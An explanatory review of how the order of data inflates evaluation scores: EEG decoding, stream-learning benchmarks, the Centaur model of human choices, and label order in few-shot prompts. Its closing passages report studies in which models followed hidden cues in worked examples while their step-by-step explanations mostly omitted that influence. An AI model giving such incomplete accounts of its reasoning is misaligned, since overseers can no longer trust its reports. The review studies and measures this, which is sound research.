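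Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Overestimated performance of auditory attention decoding caused by experimental design*, compared the two designs in another task. Participants heard voices from four directions and attended to one, and a classifier had to identify the attended direction from EEG. In earlier recordings from the same laboratory, that direction had stayed the same for ten trials in a row. Yan and colleagues recorded 16 new people listening to the same speech, but put the 40 trials in random order.

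With one second of EEG, one network's accuracy was 92.3% on the block recordings and 29.1% on the new ones, where chance was 25%. The researchers had kept whole trials out of training, a common precaution, but the test trials still came from the same blocks as the training trials. They also gave the new recordings arbitrary labels, one for the first ten trials, another for the next ten, and so on. A second network, which had scored 29.4% with the real direction labels, scored 64.1% with the arbitrary ones.

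Yan and colleagues found some support for the view that blocks strengthen the brain's response. In the block recordings, brain rhythms between 8 and 14 cycles per second, a range linked to spatial attention in hearing, lined up more consistently from trial to trial. The comparison is between different groups of people, so the block design may not be the only cause.

One method worked about equally well in both designs. It used the EEG to reconstruct how the loudness of the attended speech rose and fell, then chose the voice that matched best, rather than predicting a direction. Loudness changes from moment to moment within every trial, so knowing which block a trial came from does not help predict it.

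## Data streams in which the last label predicts the next

The classifiers in the EEG experiments had to use drift to infer when a recording was made. Programs that learn from a data stream can use the order more directly, because the standard test gives them each item's correct label before the next item arrives.

Researchers usually score online learners, which update themselves after every item, with a procedure called test-then-train, or prequential evaluation. When an item arrives, the program predicts its label. The experimenter then reveals the true label, marks the prediction and lets the program learn from the item. If aₜ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, the accuracy after t items is

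Aₜ = ((t − 1)Aₜ₋₁ + aₜ)/t.

The program predicts each item's label before receiving it, so every item is used for both testing and training. But when item t arrives, the program has already received the labels of all the earlier items, which the experimenter can't withhold because the program needs them for training. If neighbouring labels tend to match, the program can score well with the last-label rule, which always predicts the previous item's label.

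### Electricity prices

In *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, Žliobaitė (2013) pointed out this problem in Electricity, one of the most popular test sets for online learners. It contains 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales, Australia. The task is to predict whether the price is above or below its average over the last 24 hours.

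The label is "down" 58% of the time. If the labels were independent, the last-label rule would be right on 0.58² + 0.42² = 51% of items. But a price that is above its daily average at two o'clock is usually still above it at half past two. *Pitfalls in Benchmarking Data Stream Classification and How to Avoid Them* (Bifet, Read and colleagues, 2013) reports that "down" is followed by "down" 87% of the time, and "up" by "up" 83% of the time. The rule is therefore right on 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.83 = 85% of items.

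Many programs designed for such data do worse than the last-label rule. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* reports 81.2% accuracy for a simple classifier, Naive Bayes, combined with a published drift detector. The detector triggers retraining on recent data when the classifier's error rate rises. Bifet and colleagues collected 16 published results on Electricity and found that only six beat the last-label rule. The best, 89.6%, came from a subset of the data.

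Runs of identical labels also distort comparisons between drift detectors. Žliobaitė simulated a program that ignores the inputs and predicts whichever label has been most common since its last restart. With no restarts, it always predicts "down" and scores 58%. When it restarts more often at random, it counts fewer labels and behaves more like the last-label rule. Its accuracy rises to 85%, although the restarts are unrelated to real changes in the market.

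Žliobaitė and colleagues later confirmed this with a classifier that did use the inputs. They tested it on the original data, a version that kept the order of the labels but shuffled the items within each class, and a fully shuffled version. The second version has the same runs of labels as the original but no real drift. Random restarts raised accuracy on the original and the second version but lowered it on the fully shuffled one, so the benefit came from the runs.

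A detector can therefore look better just because it raises more false alarms. In *McDiarmid Drift Detection Methods for Evolving Data Streams* (2017), detectors that raised more alarms usually led to higher accuracy on real data, and retraining without any detection ranked first or second. Accuracy with the paper's own detectors also rose as they were set to raise alarms more readily.

### Poker hands in a different order

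The runs in Electricity reflect how prices behave, but those in another popular data set, Poker-hand, come only from the order of the file. Each of its 1,025,010 items describes five cards, and the task is to name the hand, such as one pair or a flush. Every hand comes from a full deck, so one hand should not help predict the next. About half of all hands contain nothing of value and about 42% contain one pair. The last-label rule should therefore score about 0.50² + 0.42² = 43%, which matches its score on the original file.

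The website of MOA, a software package for stream learning, offers a "normalized" version of the same data in a different order. The rule scores 74.5% on this version, while Naive Bayes with the drift detector scores 62.0%. *Challenges in Benchmarking* reports finding no explanation for the new order. A researcher who used only this file might wrongly conclude that consecutive poker hands tend to be of the same type.

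### Photographs that the rule never uses

The same problem affects much larger tests with image-recognition networks. *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined two streams of photographs ordered by timestamp. CGLM has about 460,000 pictures from Wikimedia Commons, and the task is to identify which of 10,788 landmarks each picture shows. CLOC has 39 million pictures from Flickr, and the task is to identify which of about 700 regions each picture was taken in.

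The blind baseline predicts the most common label among the last K items. With K = 1, it simply repeats the last label, and it scores 50% on CGLM, where random guessing scores 0.01%. On CLOC, its best score is 17%, with K = 10, compared with about 2% for random guessing. This is probably because people upload several pictures of the same place at once.

To test whether a network could exploit this too, Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt. They took a network already trained on images, froze all but its last layer, and trained that layer only on the newest pictures. On CGLM, it scored over 30 percentage points higher than the best earlier method. At the end of the stream, they used new pictures from the whole period to test what it had retained.

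| Training | CGLM, next items | CGLM, retained | CLOC, next items | CLOC, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest pictures, last layer only (OverAdapt) | 82% | 5% | 27% | 1% |
| Newest pictures, whole network | 78% | 7% | 24% | 1% |
| Random sample of all past pictures, whole network | 34% | 42% | 14% | 18% |

The networks trained on the newest pictures did best on the next items but could recognise almost nothing from earlier in the stream. This forgetting doesn't prove that they relied on the order, since a network might also lose old knowledge while adapting well to new conditions. Hammoud and colleagues therefore needed a test that removed the cue.

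### Scoring against the last-label rule

One repair keeps the test as it is and changes the score. Bifet and colleagues proposed a measure now known as kappa-temporal,

κ_per = (p − p_per)/(1 − p_per),

where p is the program's accuracy and p_per is that of the last-label rule. A perfect program scores 1, one that only matches the rule scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score. The table applies the formula to the accuracies in *Challenges in Benchmarking*. Forest Covertype, the third data set, asks for the type of tree cover on small squares of land, and neighbouring squares probably appear close together in the file.

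| Data set | Last-label rule | Naive Bayes with drift detector | Kappa-temporal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 85.3% | 81.2% | −0.28 |
| Poker-hand, re-ordered | 74.5% | 62.0% | −0.49 |
| Forest Covertype | 95.1% | 88.0% | −1.43 |

The older kappa statistic, κ, has the same form but compares the program with random guesses that use each label as often as the program does. On Electricity, random guesses that use each label as often as the last-label rule does would be right 51% of the time. The rule itself is right 85% of the time, so its κ is (0.85 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51), or about 0.7, which looks like real skill.

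Kappa-temporal can mislead when one label is very common. In a data set of ozone measurements, 97% of days are normal and the last-label rule scores 94%. A program that always answers "normal" gets a kappa-temporal of (0.97 − 0.94)/(1 − 0.94) = 0.5. Žliobaitė and colleagues therefore recommend a combined measure,

κ⁺ = √(max(0, κ) × max(0, κ_per)).

This gives the ozone program zero, because its ordinary kappa is zero. (Bifet and colleagues had used the symbol κ⁺ for kappa-temporal itself, so the same symbol has different meanings in the two papers.)

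Even the combined measure corrects for only one kind of pattern. On the earlier list that goes left, left, right, right, a blind rule that follows the pattern would get a perfect 1 on both kappas. *Challenges in Benchmarking* calls kappa-temporal "palliative" because it leaves the dependence in the data. The paper also considers the measure unsuitable for programs that never receive the true labels, because the last-label rule uses information that they lack.

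### Testing further ahead

Hammoud and colleagues changed the test instead. Rather than scoring the program on the next item, they skip S items and score it on the one after that:

aₜ = 1 if the program trained up to item t correctly labels item t + 1 + S, and 0 otherwise.

They average these scores in the usual way and call the result near-future accuracy. To choose the gap S, they run the blind baseline at increasing gaps, using the best K for each, until it does no better than random guessing. They take the smallest such gap because the world may change over a longer one, and the program would score lower for not predicting the change. The gap is 256 pictures for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC.

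On the new test, the networks trained on the newest pictures lost about 70 percentage points on CGLM and fell well behind those trained on a random sample of past pictures, which scored about the same as before. Hammoud and colleagues also compared existing methods, allowing plenty of computation. The best was CosineFC, which was not designed for fast-changing streams and scored 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC.

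Recent data still had some value. Networks trained on half new and half old pictures scored at least about as high on near-future accuracy as those trained on a random sample. The result is therefore evidence against training only on the newest pictures, not against adapting to recent ones.

Even when a gap makes the blind baseline fail, other cues may remain. In Electricity, the autocorrelation of the labels peaks every 48 records, or 24 hours, because demand follows a daily cycle. With a gap of a few hours, a program would still have the label from the same time the day before. Hammoud and colleagues note that their method removes correlations between labels but not between pictures. They add that it may not be a definitive measure of rapid adaptation.

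### When a program should use the last label

Žliobaitė and colleagues recommend adding recent labels to the inputs. Doing so substantially improved several classifiers on Electricity and Forest Covertype, though often not enough to beat the last-label rule by much. Using past values is legitimate in forecasting tasks such as predicting prices.

Read (2018) argues in *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* that any stream whose underlying rules change must have some dependence over time. If the rules switch at an unknown moment, evidence that they had switched by the last item is also evidence about the current item. He concludes that programs should model this dependence instead of treating it as a nuisance. However, his argument doesn't show that the last label must help predict the next. The link between inputs and labels could change while the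 labels remained as random as coin tosses, and the last-label rule would score 50% throughout.

Whether a program can properly use the last label depends partly on whether it will have that label in real use. Electricity prices become known quickly, but a bank may confirm card fraud only weeks later (Prati and de Faria, 2026, *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*). Lenders never find out whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. A photo service could reasonably predict that a user's second picture shows the same landmark as the first, but only if someone has already labelled the first.

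Even when the last label is available, a high score on Electricity doesn't show that a program has adapted to change, which is what researchers were using the dataset to measure. The order of examples in the rearranged Poker-hand file doesn't help identify hands dealt from a real deck.

### What later benchmarks adopted

The field's standard tools now include both repairs. MOA's *temporal dependency in classification* reports that the software now includes the last-label rule and kappa-temporal, and *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual Learning* (2024) lists near-future accuracy among the measures for online learning. But the old data sets remained in use. In 2022, nine years after the first warning, Read and Žliobaitė still described Electricity as a common benchmark.

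Prati and de Faria's newer approach monitors the share of each class that the classifier labels correctly, to avoid false alarms when one label becomes more common but the classifier is as good as before. This wouldn't expose the last-label rule, because the rule correctly labels 87% of the "down" items in Electricity and 83% of the "up" items.

Researchers have paid more attention to order in test-time adaptation, in which a trained model adjusts to test items without their labels. For example, a model trained on clear photographs might adapt to foggy ones. Some methods adjust to the average features of each batch. If a batch contains only dogs, such a method may remove what the dogs have in common as if it were an effect of the fog. Sorting the items by class can therefore lower the score, and a shuffled test can overstate how well a method would work in use. Sacilotti, dos Santos and Almeida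 (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation via Dual Distillation for Videos Under Severe Distribution Shifts*, note that many methods designed for single images do badly on video, where neighbouring frames are alike.

Some recent work makes the order an explicit part of the test. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) describes four standard settings, two with randomly mixed batches and two in which a few classes can dominate each batch. It uses the hardest of these, in which the conditions also change over time. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also treats changing conditions and correlation between neighbouring items as separate properties of a stream.

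*Order-Aware Test-Time Adaptation* (Kim, Schlesinger and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses the order of the data. Its program estimates how often one class follows another, using the model's own predictions because true labels aren't available. If motion-sensor readings could indicate either walking or running and the person was just sitting, the program favours walking. The program also checks whether these estimates predict the model's recent outputs better than overall class frequencies do. If they don't, it relies mainly on the original model.

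The method raised the accuracy of unadapted models by an average of about 1.5 percentage points across camera-trap pictures, body-sensor readings and social-media posts. Kim and colleagues tested it on the users and camera locations with the longest continuous records, so the gain may be smaller where records are short or broken up.

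## Centaur and the record of earlier choices

In the data-stream tests, each program received an item's correct label before predicting the next one. Centaur, a language model that predicts how people behave in psychology experiments, works under similar conditions. It receives a description of an experiment and a participant's choices so far, then predicts the next choice. The correct answer on each trial is the choice the participant made. If people's choices follow patterns, a model can use the earlier ones to predict the next, even if it ignores the task.

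Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the model in *Centaur* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model from Meta, on Psych-101, a data set they had assembled. Psych-101 contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments, all written out as text. For a game with two slot machines, the text lists which machine the participant chose each time and how many points it gave. The training adjusted the model based only on its predictions of the choices, not of the surrounding text.

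Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with cognitive models, which are formulas psychologists developed for particular tasks, such as weighing gambles or learning from rewards. Centaur predicted people's choices better than these models in all but one experiment. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that even perfect prediction would not show that a model reaches its answers the way people do. A narrower dispute is over how much of Centaur's accuracy comes from the task and how much from the record of earlier choices.

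### How the predictions are scored

Centaur gives a probability to every possible choice. Its score on a trial is the negative log-likelihood,

−ln p,

where p is the probability that it gave to the choice the person made. Lower scores are better. A model scores 0.22 if it gave that choice 80%, 0.69 if it gave it 50% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. Guessing evenly among k options always scores ln k, which is 0.69 for two options and 1.39 for four.

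Binz and colleagues report average scores of 0.44 for Centaur, 0.56 for the cognitive models and 0.58 for Llama without the extra training. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice actually made.

A blind baseline can do well on this measure. Suppose a participant chooses between two buttons and repeats their last choice 80% of the time. A rule that always gives 80% to the last choice and 20% to the other scores

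0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50

without any information about the task.

### Why people's choices depend on earlier ones

Habits and learned sequences, like those in the serial reaction time task, are two reasons.

But much of the dependence comes from sensible responses to the task. Someone who finds that one slot machine gives about 85 points and another about 50 will mostly keep choosing the first. A cautious person will repeatedly choose safe options. In the Columbia card task, participants turn over cards one at a time until they decide to stop or hit a losing card, so they often press the same key many times in a row.

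A list of choices can therefore carry information about the task. A long run of choices of the same slot machine suggests that it gave many points, even if the list leaves the points out. The list also shows which key is pressed most often, which is useful whatever the order. If 90% of key presses in the card task turn over a card, a rule that always assigns that key a probability of 90% scores 0.33.

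### Predicting choices without the task

*Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from dependence between successive choices. When Xie and Zhu removed the task from some prompts, Centaur still beat the cognitive models. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reconstructs the altered prompts. For one slot-machine task, the prompt kept only the available keys, the markers between rounds and the participant's choices.

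For other tasks, Xie and Zhu kept the description but removed the earlier choices, and Centaur did worse. This could mean that it relies on habits. But in one of these tasks, where people choose between two options that differ in several features, Centaur may instead use the earlier choices to infer which features people care about. It also needs the description of the options in this task. In Oh and Gobet's test, it scored 0.06 with the full prompt (lower is better) and 0.74, slightly worse than guessing, with only the choices.

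In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the prompts for four tasks by removing the instructions, replacing them with a misleading one, or removing everything except the choices. Centaur beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the choices remained. The full prompt always gave the best predictions. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial patterns, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate responses.

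The misleading instruction was to produce the letter J for every choice. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood it to predict J every time. But Centaur was trained to predict what participants do, and the record showed these participants pressing other keys as well. Someone who understood the instruction could still predict another key, because the participant was plainly not following it.

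Removing the instructions is also a weak test of whether Centaur uses the task. In one of the four tasks, participants decide whether to plant trees in two gardens, and every trial states the tree's leafiness and branchiness, the garden and the points earned. Centaur was trained on many records of this experiment, so it could probably recognise the task from the trials alone.

The result with only the choices is stronger evidence, but what it shows depends on how good the cognitive models are. Oh and Gobet ran the original Centaur on the same four tasks. Unlike Liu and Ding's, their "choices only" prompt also lists the available keys.

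| Task | Centaur, full prompt | Centaur, no instructions | Centaur, choices only | Cognitive model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines with related payouts | 1.82 | 1.95 | 2.62 | 2.76 | 3.40 |
| Judgement from several cues | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 1.92 | 2.20 |
| Planting trees in two gardens | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Learning several reward tasks | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.04 | 1.10 |

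In the gardening task, the cognitive model does worse than guessing. Given only the earlier choices, Centaur beats that model but does no better than guessing, so the win is not evidence that Centaur found a useful pattern in the choices. In the last task, the cognitive model does only slightly better than guessing. Centaur keeps about half of its usual advantage over guessing when given only the choices, so they clearly help in that task.

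Centaur's published lead over the cognitive models is also largest on these four tasks, so they are a poor guide to the other experiments. Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, made a similar point in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, noting that Liu and Ding had tested only four tasks and that Centaur still did best with the full prompt. He still thought Liu and Ding had shifted the burden of proof. The Centaur team did not respond to Live Science before publication and does not appear to have published a reply since.

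### Removing one kind of information at a time

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut on many more experiments. They trained their own models on Psych-101 and used eight of them, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, for the main tests. These models predicted new participants about as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion parameters.

They divided the information in each prompt into the instructions, the stimuli, the feedback after each choice, and the choices themselves. Then they removed more and more of it, as in this slot-machine game.

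| Version of the prompt | What remains |
|---|---|
| Full | Instructions, and a record of every choice and its points |
| No instructions | The same record of choices and points |
| Masked | A list of the keys, and a record in which every payout reads "some points" |
| Choices only | A list of the keys and the participant's choices |

The masked version removes the number of points but keeps the familiar layout of the sentences. Unlike earlier tests, it therefore distinguishes whether a model uses the number of points or only needs the layout to find the earlier choices.

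Oh and Gobet measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived each change:

R = (ln k − score with the altered prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt).

R is 1 if the change does not reduce the model's performance, 0 if the model does no better than guessing, and negative if the model does worse than guessing. R averaged 0.84 without instructions, −0.12 with the masked prompt and −0.26 with only the choices.

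Oh and Gobet altered the prompts for 32 experiments, but the abstract mentions only the 27 that the averages cover. The other five had mixed or continuous responses, so there was no single chance level to put in the formula.

The abstract also states that masking the stimuli and feedback "destroys 75.7% of learned information". In the main text, this figure is a share of the total loss. R fell by 1.26, from 1 to −0.26, and the step from no instructions to the masked prompt accounted for 0.96 of that, or about 76%. After masking, the models on average kept none of their advantage over guessing, not the 24% that the figure might suggest.

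These results rule out the strongest version of the shortcut, in which the earlier choices contain everything the model uses. They also make it unlikely that the models just needed the familiar layout. But Xie and Zhu claimed only that much of Centaur's advantage over the cognitive models comes from the earlier choices, and an average below zero does not settle that.

### What the average hides

R varied widely between experiments. Given only the choices, Oh and Gobet's models did at least as well as guessing in 20 of the 27. Oh and Gobet also ran the same test on the original Centaur. Its average R, calculated from their published scores, is nearly the same, at −0.26. But its median is about 0.25, so in a typical experiment Centaur kept about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. In the Columbia card task, it kept more than 80%.

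One experiment is responsible for almost all of Centaur's negative average. In a task about learning from rewards, guessing scores 0.69 and Centaur scored 0.50 with the full prompt, so the denominator of R is only 0.19. With only the choices, it scored 2.01, which gives

R = (0.69 − 2.01)/0.19 ≈ −6.9.

Without this experiment, the average would be about zero. Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the small denominator distorts the results for this task, but they still include the task in the average.

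Some scores also fell below chance because the altered prompt made guessing harder. In one experiment, participants saw one of two pairs of spaceships and chose a ship from that pair. The masked and choices-only prompts listed all four ships but left out which pair was on offer. Guessing evenly among four ships scores 1.39. Centaur scored 1.23 with only the choices, which is better than guessing from the same prompt. But Oh and Gobet compared it with 0.69, the score for guessing between two ships, which made R about −2.6.

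The altered prompts also differed from the complete records used in training, where a payout was always a number, so the models may have treated "some points" as a real value. Oh and Gobet found signs of this in a subway route-finding task. Their models kept 57% of their advantage with only the choices but 37% with the masked prompt, which contained more information. Part of the loss from masking may therefore come from the unfamiliar prompt rather than the missing information.

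Training a separate model on the choices alone would give a fairer measure, because such prompts would match its training data. Its score would show how much can be predicted from the record of choices and would serve as a blind baseline for Centaur. Neither side has reported this test.

The existing scores partly support Xie and Zhu. Of the 27 experiments, 26 have a published score for a cognitive model. Given only the earlier choices, the original Centaur beats that score in at least eight. The comparison is uncertain for some of the others because Binz and colleagues published only a combined score for several experiments. In most experiments, Centaur loses its lead without the stimuli and feedback.

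The cognitive models may also be at a disadvantage if they leave out habits. A formula for choosing between gambles might describe exactly how a person weighs risk and still predict their choices less accurately than a model that picks up their tendency to press the left key. If the formula included a tendency to repeat earlier responses, the comparison would show how much of the gap comes from that habit.

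### Shuffling the earlier trials

Oh and Gobet also ran an order-permutation test on two experiments. For each prediction, they shuffled the earlier trials 50 times, keeping each choice paired with its stimuli, and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied.

In the first experiment, 768 people saw sets of three objects and picked the odd one out. The sets were independent, and participants received no feedback. Shuffling the earlier trials barely changed the models' predictions, so the models were not relying on recent runs or alternations. Shuffling doesn't change how often a participant pressed each key, so the models may still have used those totals.

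In the second, 1,295 people chose between money now and money later. Each offer depended on the previous answer, so someone who turned down a delayed payment might next see a larger one. Shuffling the trials did change the predictions, as Oh and Gobet had expected. This result is weaker evidence about the shortcut, because the predictions would have changed whether the model used the real information about the task in the order or relied on a habit of repeating.

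The contrast fits Oh and Gobet's view that the models use order only where it matters. But the contrast rests on one experiment of each kind. Oh and Gobet could find only one suitable task with independent trials, because most experiments in Psych-101 have some dependence between trials.

### Tests on new tasks and simulated participants

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. In a game with three slot machines, it scored 0.42 and the cognitive model 0.98. This is good evidence that Centaur did not simply memorise Psych-101, but a shortcut based on earlier choices could work just as well in a new task. People who tend to stay with a slot machine that pays well will do so whether there are two machines or three.

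Simulations provide better evidence against the shortcut, because they remove the record of human choices. In three kinds of experiment, Binz and colleagues had Centaur make every choice in the session, adding each one and its outcome to the prompt before the next. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur earned about as many points as people did and was about as likely to explore the machine it knew less about. It could hardly have scored that well by copying its own earlier choices and ignoring the payouts. This shows that Centaur can use the rest of the prompt, but not how much it relies on people's choices when they are available.

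### The record as information about a person

Earlier choices can also help predict later ones because they show what kind of person is choosing, which is different from a habit carried over from the last trial or a clue about the current task. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cross-Centaur* by having 601 participants each do up to six of 12 tasks. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on Psych-101 and then on their own data, so that it could use a person's record in one task to predict their choices in another.

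They then replaced that record with another person's, or removed it. In every condition, the model still received the participant's earlier choices in the task it was predicting.

| Kind of task predicted | Own record from another task | Another person's record | No record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot machines | 0.774 | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Risk and delay | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
| Categories and estimates | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.804 |
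| Cooperation and fairness | 1.065 | 1.119 | 1.125 |

The person's own record always gave the best predictions, and it helped most in tasks about risk and delay. A run of choices in one task can't continue into a different task with different options, so the benefit probably came from lasting differences between people, such as how willing they are to take risks. Using the record this way is legitimate if the aim is to predict a particular person.

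Unlike deleting the record, replacing it with another person's keeps the prompt in its usual form. Deletion did more harm than replacement for all four kinds of task, even though another person's record contains nothing about the participant. Some of the harm from deletion may therefore come from giving the model a kind of prompt it did not see in training, although another person's choices might also help by showing how people generally behave.

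## Worked examples in a prompt and the order of their labels

Centaur's prompts contain a record of what a participant chose. In few-shot prompting, the prompt writer deliberately creates a similar record by putting a few solved problems before the one the model has to answer. The model's weights don't change, so these examples are its only guide to what the writer wants. They also form a short list of trials with their answers, and their order can affect the model's answer to the last problem.

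Suppose a model has to label film reviews and sees four examples first.

| | Review | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Beautiful film | Positive |
| Example 2 | Subpar acting | Negative |
| Example 3 | A joy from start to finish | Positive |
| Example 4 | Two wasted hours | Negative |
| Question | Dull and far too long | ? |

A model that continues the alternation answers "positive", which is wrong. One that repeats the last label answers "negative", which is right, but it hasn't used the review.

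Experimenters usually put many different questions after the same examples. If half of the reviews are positive, both habits score 50%, so the order doesn't reveal the answers as it can in a list of left and right trials. But it can hide a real ability by biasing the model towards one label. If the question completes a balanced set, counting the labels does reveal the answer, just as it reveals the last answer in a balanced exam key to a student.

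### The pull of the last label

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that reordering the four film reviews in a prompt could change the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat labels that were common in the examples or near the end of the prompt. After two positive examples followed by two negative ones, it mostly answered "negative". After three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were "negative", so the last label had more influence than the most common one.

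To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the question with "N/A", which has no sentiment. After one negative and one positive example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive. They then divided each label's probability for the real question by its probability for "N/A". If GPT-3 gives a review a 60% chance of being positive, the scores become 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 for "positive" and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05 for "negative", so the answer changes to "negative". The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

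A bias towards the last label can't explain all the effects of order. *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples on versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3. These orders contain six label patterns, including both alternating ones, and no pattern was consistently best. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6% with the next largest. Most of the bad orders made a model give one label far too often. Correcting the probabilities as Zhao and colleagues had done improved accuracy, but the order still made a large difference.

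### Alternating labels

In *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, Guo and Yuan (2026) tested alternation more directly. They gave five models (8 or 9 billion parameters each) the same examples in strict alternation (PNPN), grouped by label (PPNN or PPPNNN), or shuffled, where P and N are the two labels. They also tried 20 pairs of label words.

The choice of label words often affected answers more than the order of the examples. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" to every question after eight alternating examples. When a model gave the same label for nearly every question, it was usually already biased toward that word without any examples. Compared with grouping the examples by label, alternating them made answers less one-sided on average in three models and slightly more one-sided in two.

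In some of the other results, models seem to continue the alternating pattern. The alternating lists began with "true", so even-length lists ended in "false" and odd-length lists ended in "true". Llama-3-8B answered "true" to 79–91% of questions after even lists of ten or more, but only 28–44% after odd lists. A model that repeated the last label would have answered "true" more often after odd lists, as would one that chose the most common label, because odd lists contain one more "true" than "false".

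A model could produce the same result by avoiding the last label, without using the alternation. Distinguishing the two explanations requires lists that end in the same label but differ earlier, as in Guo and Yuan's results for "ancient" and "modern". After alternating examples ending in "modern", three of the five models answered "ancient" at least 93% of the time. After groups such as PPNN, which also end in "modern", all five answered "modern" at least 83% of the time. Avoiding the last label would have favoured "ancient" in both cases. The models may instead have continued the alternation in the first case and the run in the second, but only a few of the 20 word pairs show this pattern clearly.

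*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) examined how three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters use the labels of worked examples. The prompts paired sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones. To separate the repetition of labels from their meaning, Gao and Gao compared prompts that used two labels twice each with otherwise identical prompts that used four labels once each. When no label was repeated, Qwen3-4B answered with a label only 10% of the time, while Llama-3.2-3B still did so 67% of the time.

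They found separate internal signals for the two kinds of information. One records whether any label has been repeated, and makes the model more likely to look up an answer among the examples. The other records what kind of sentence came before each label, and determines which label the model looks up. These models therefore use repetition to detect that there is a rule to follow, and the content of the examples to identify it.

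Gao and Gao also found about two dozen components in Qwen3-4B that make the model less likely to choose the most recent label. When these were switched off, the model preferred whichever label came last. The components roughly cancelled that preference in prompts with twelve examples. In prompts with six, they made the model favor the other label, which would look like continuing the pattern if the labels alternated. Reordering the examples still changed the odds between the two labels by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts.

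### Examples that all have the same label

According to *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), examples help mainly by showing what the inputs look like and which labels are possible. Giving the examples random labels therefore does little harm on many tasks. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) found that giving them all the same label does much more harm. In one task, six models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters decided whether a description fitted a dog or a cat. After eight examples all labelled "cat", they were right about dogs 0–12% of the time, compared with 51–86% after a balanced set.

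Liu scored only the questions about dogs, so a model that always answers "cat" would get 0%, though it would get 50% on a balanced test. The low scores show a strong preference for the repeated label, not a loss of the ability to tell dogs from cats. The middle layers of one Llama model favoured the right answer almost every time, but later layers overrode it. When Liu replaced some of another model's internal activity with activity from a balanced prompt, the average probability of "dog" rose from 5% to 43%, almost the same as with the balanced prompt itself.

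The order of the labels mattered here too. Changing the eighth example to one labelled "dog" raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while changing the first had no effect. Liu recommends ending a prompt with a correct example of a different label. But the 100% result has the same weakness, because a model that repeated the last label would also get every dog right. Testing the model on cats would show whether the new example restored the skill or only reversed the model's label preference.

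These were base models, which have not been further trained to act as assistants. Liu also tested two assistant models in their usual chat format. One had a gap of only 18 percentage points between balanced and one-label prompts, and the other did better after the one-label prompt.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and others tested a multiple-choice version of this by rearranging the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 became more likely to answer A to new questions, and their step-by-step explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. An experimenter has to move the correct options within the examples to expose this problem, because shuffling the examples leaves every answer as A.

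In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) examined whether newer models mention such influences. They added a misleading cue to questions, selected the cases in which a model changed its answer to match the cue, and had another model judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged the cue's effect. In one test, a black square marked the correct option in every worked example and a possibly wrong option in the final question. Among cases where the model switched to the marked option, three reasoning models from around the start of 2025 acknowledged the square's influence 17%, 25% and 35% of the time. The highest rate for a non-reasoning model was 3%.

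In another test, the examples included the question itself with a wrong answer, and the prompt warned that some labels might be wrong. One reasoning model acknowledged the effect 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best ordinary model. Chua and Evans did not test prompts in which the answer was always A, so their results don't show whether reasoning models would mention that pattern. Even the reasoning models usually left out the influence of the black square, so an experimenter can't rule out a cue just because it is missing from the written reasoning.

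### Newer models and longer prompts

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of examples for each task, each in ten orders, on 14 open models with up to 27 billion parameters and on GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Changing the order gave accuracy an average standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.3 points from changing the set. With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2.0 points usually means a gap of about six points between the best and the worst, far less than the most extreme differences in GPT-3.

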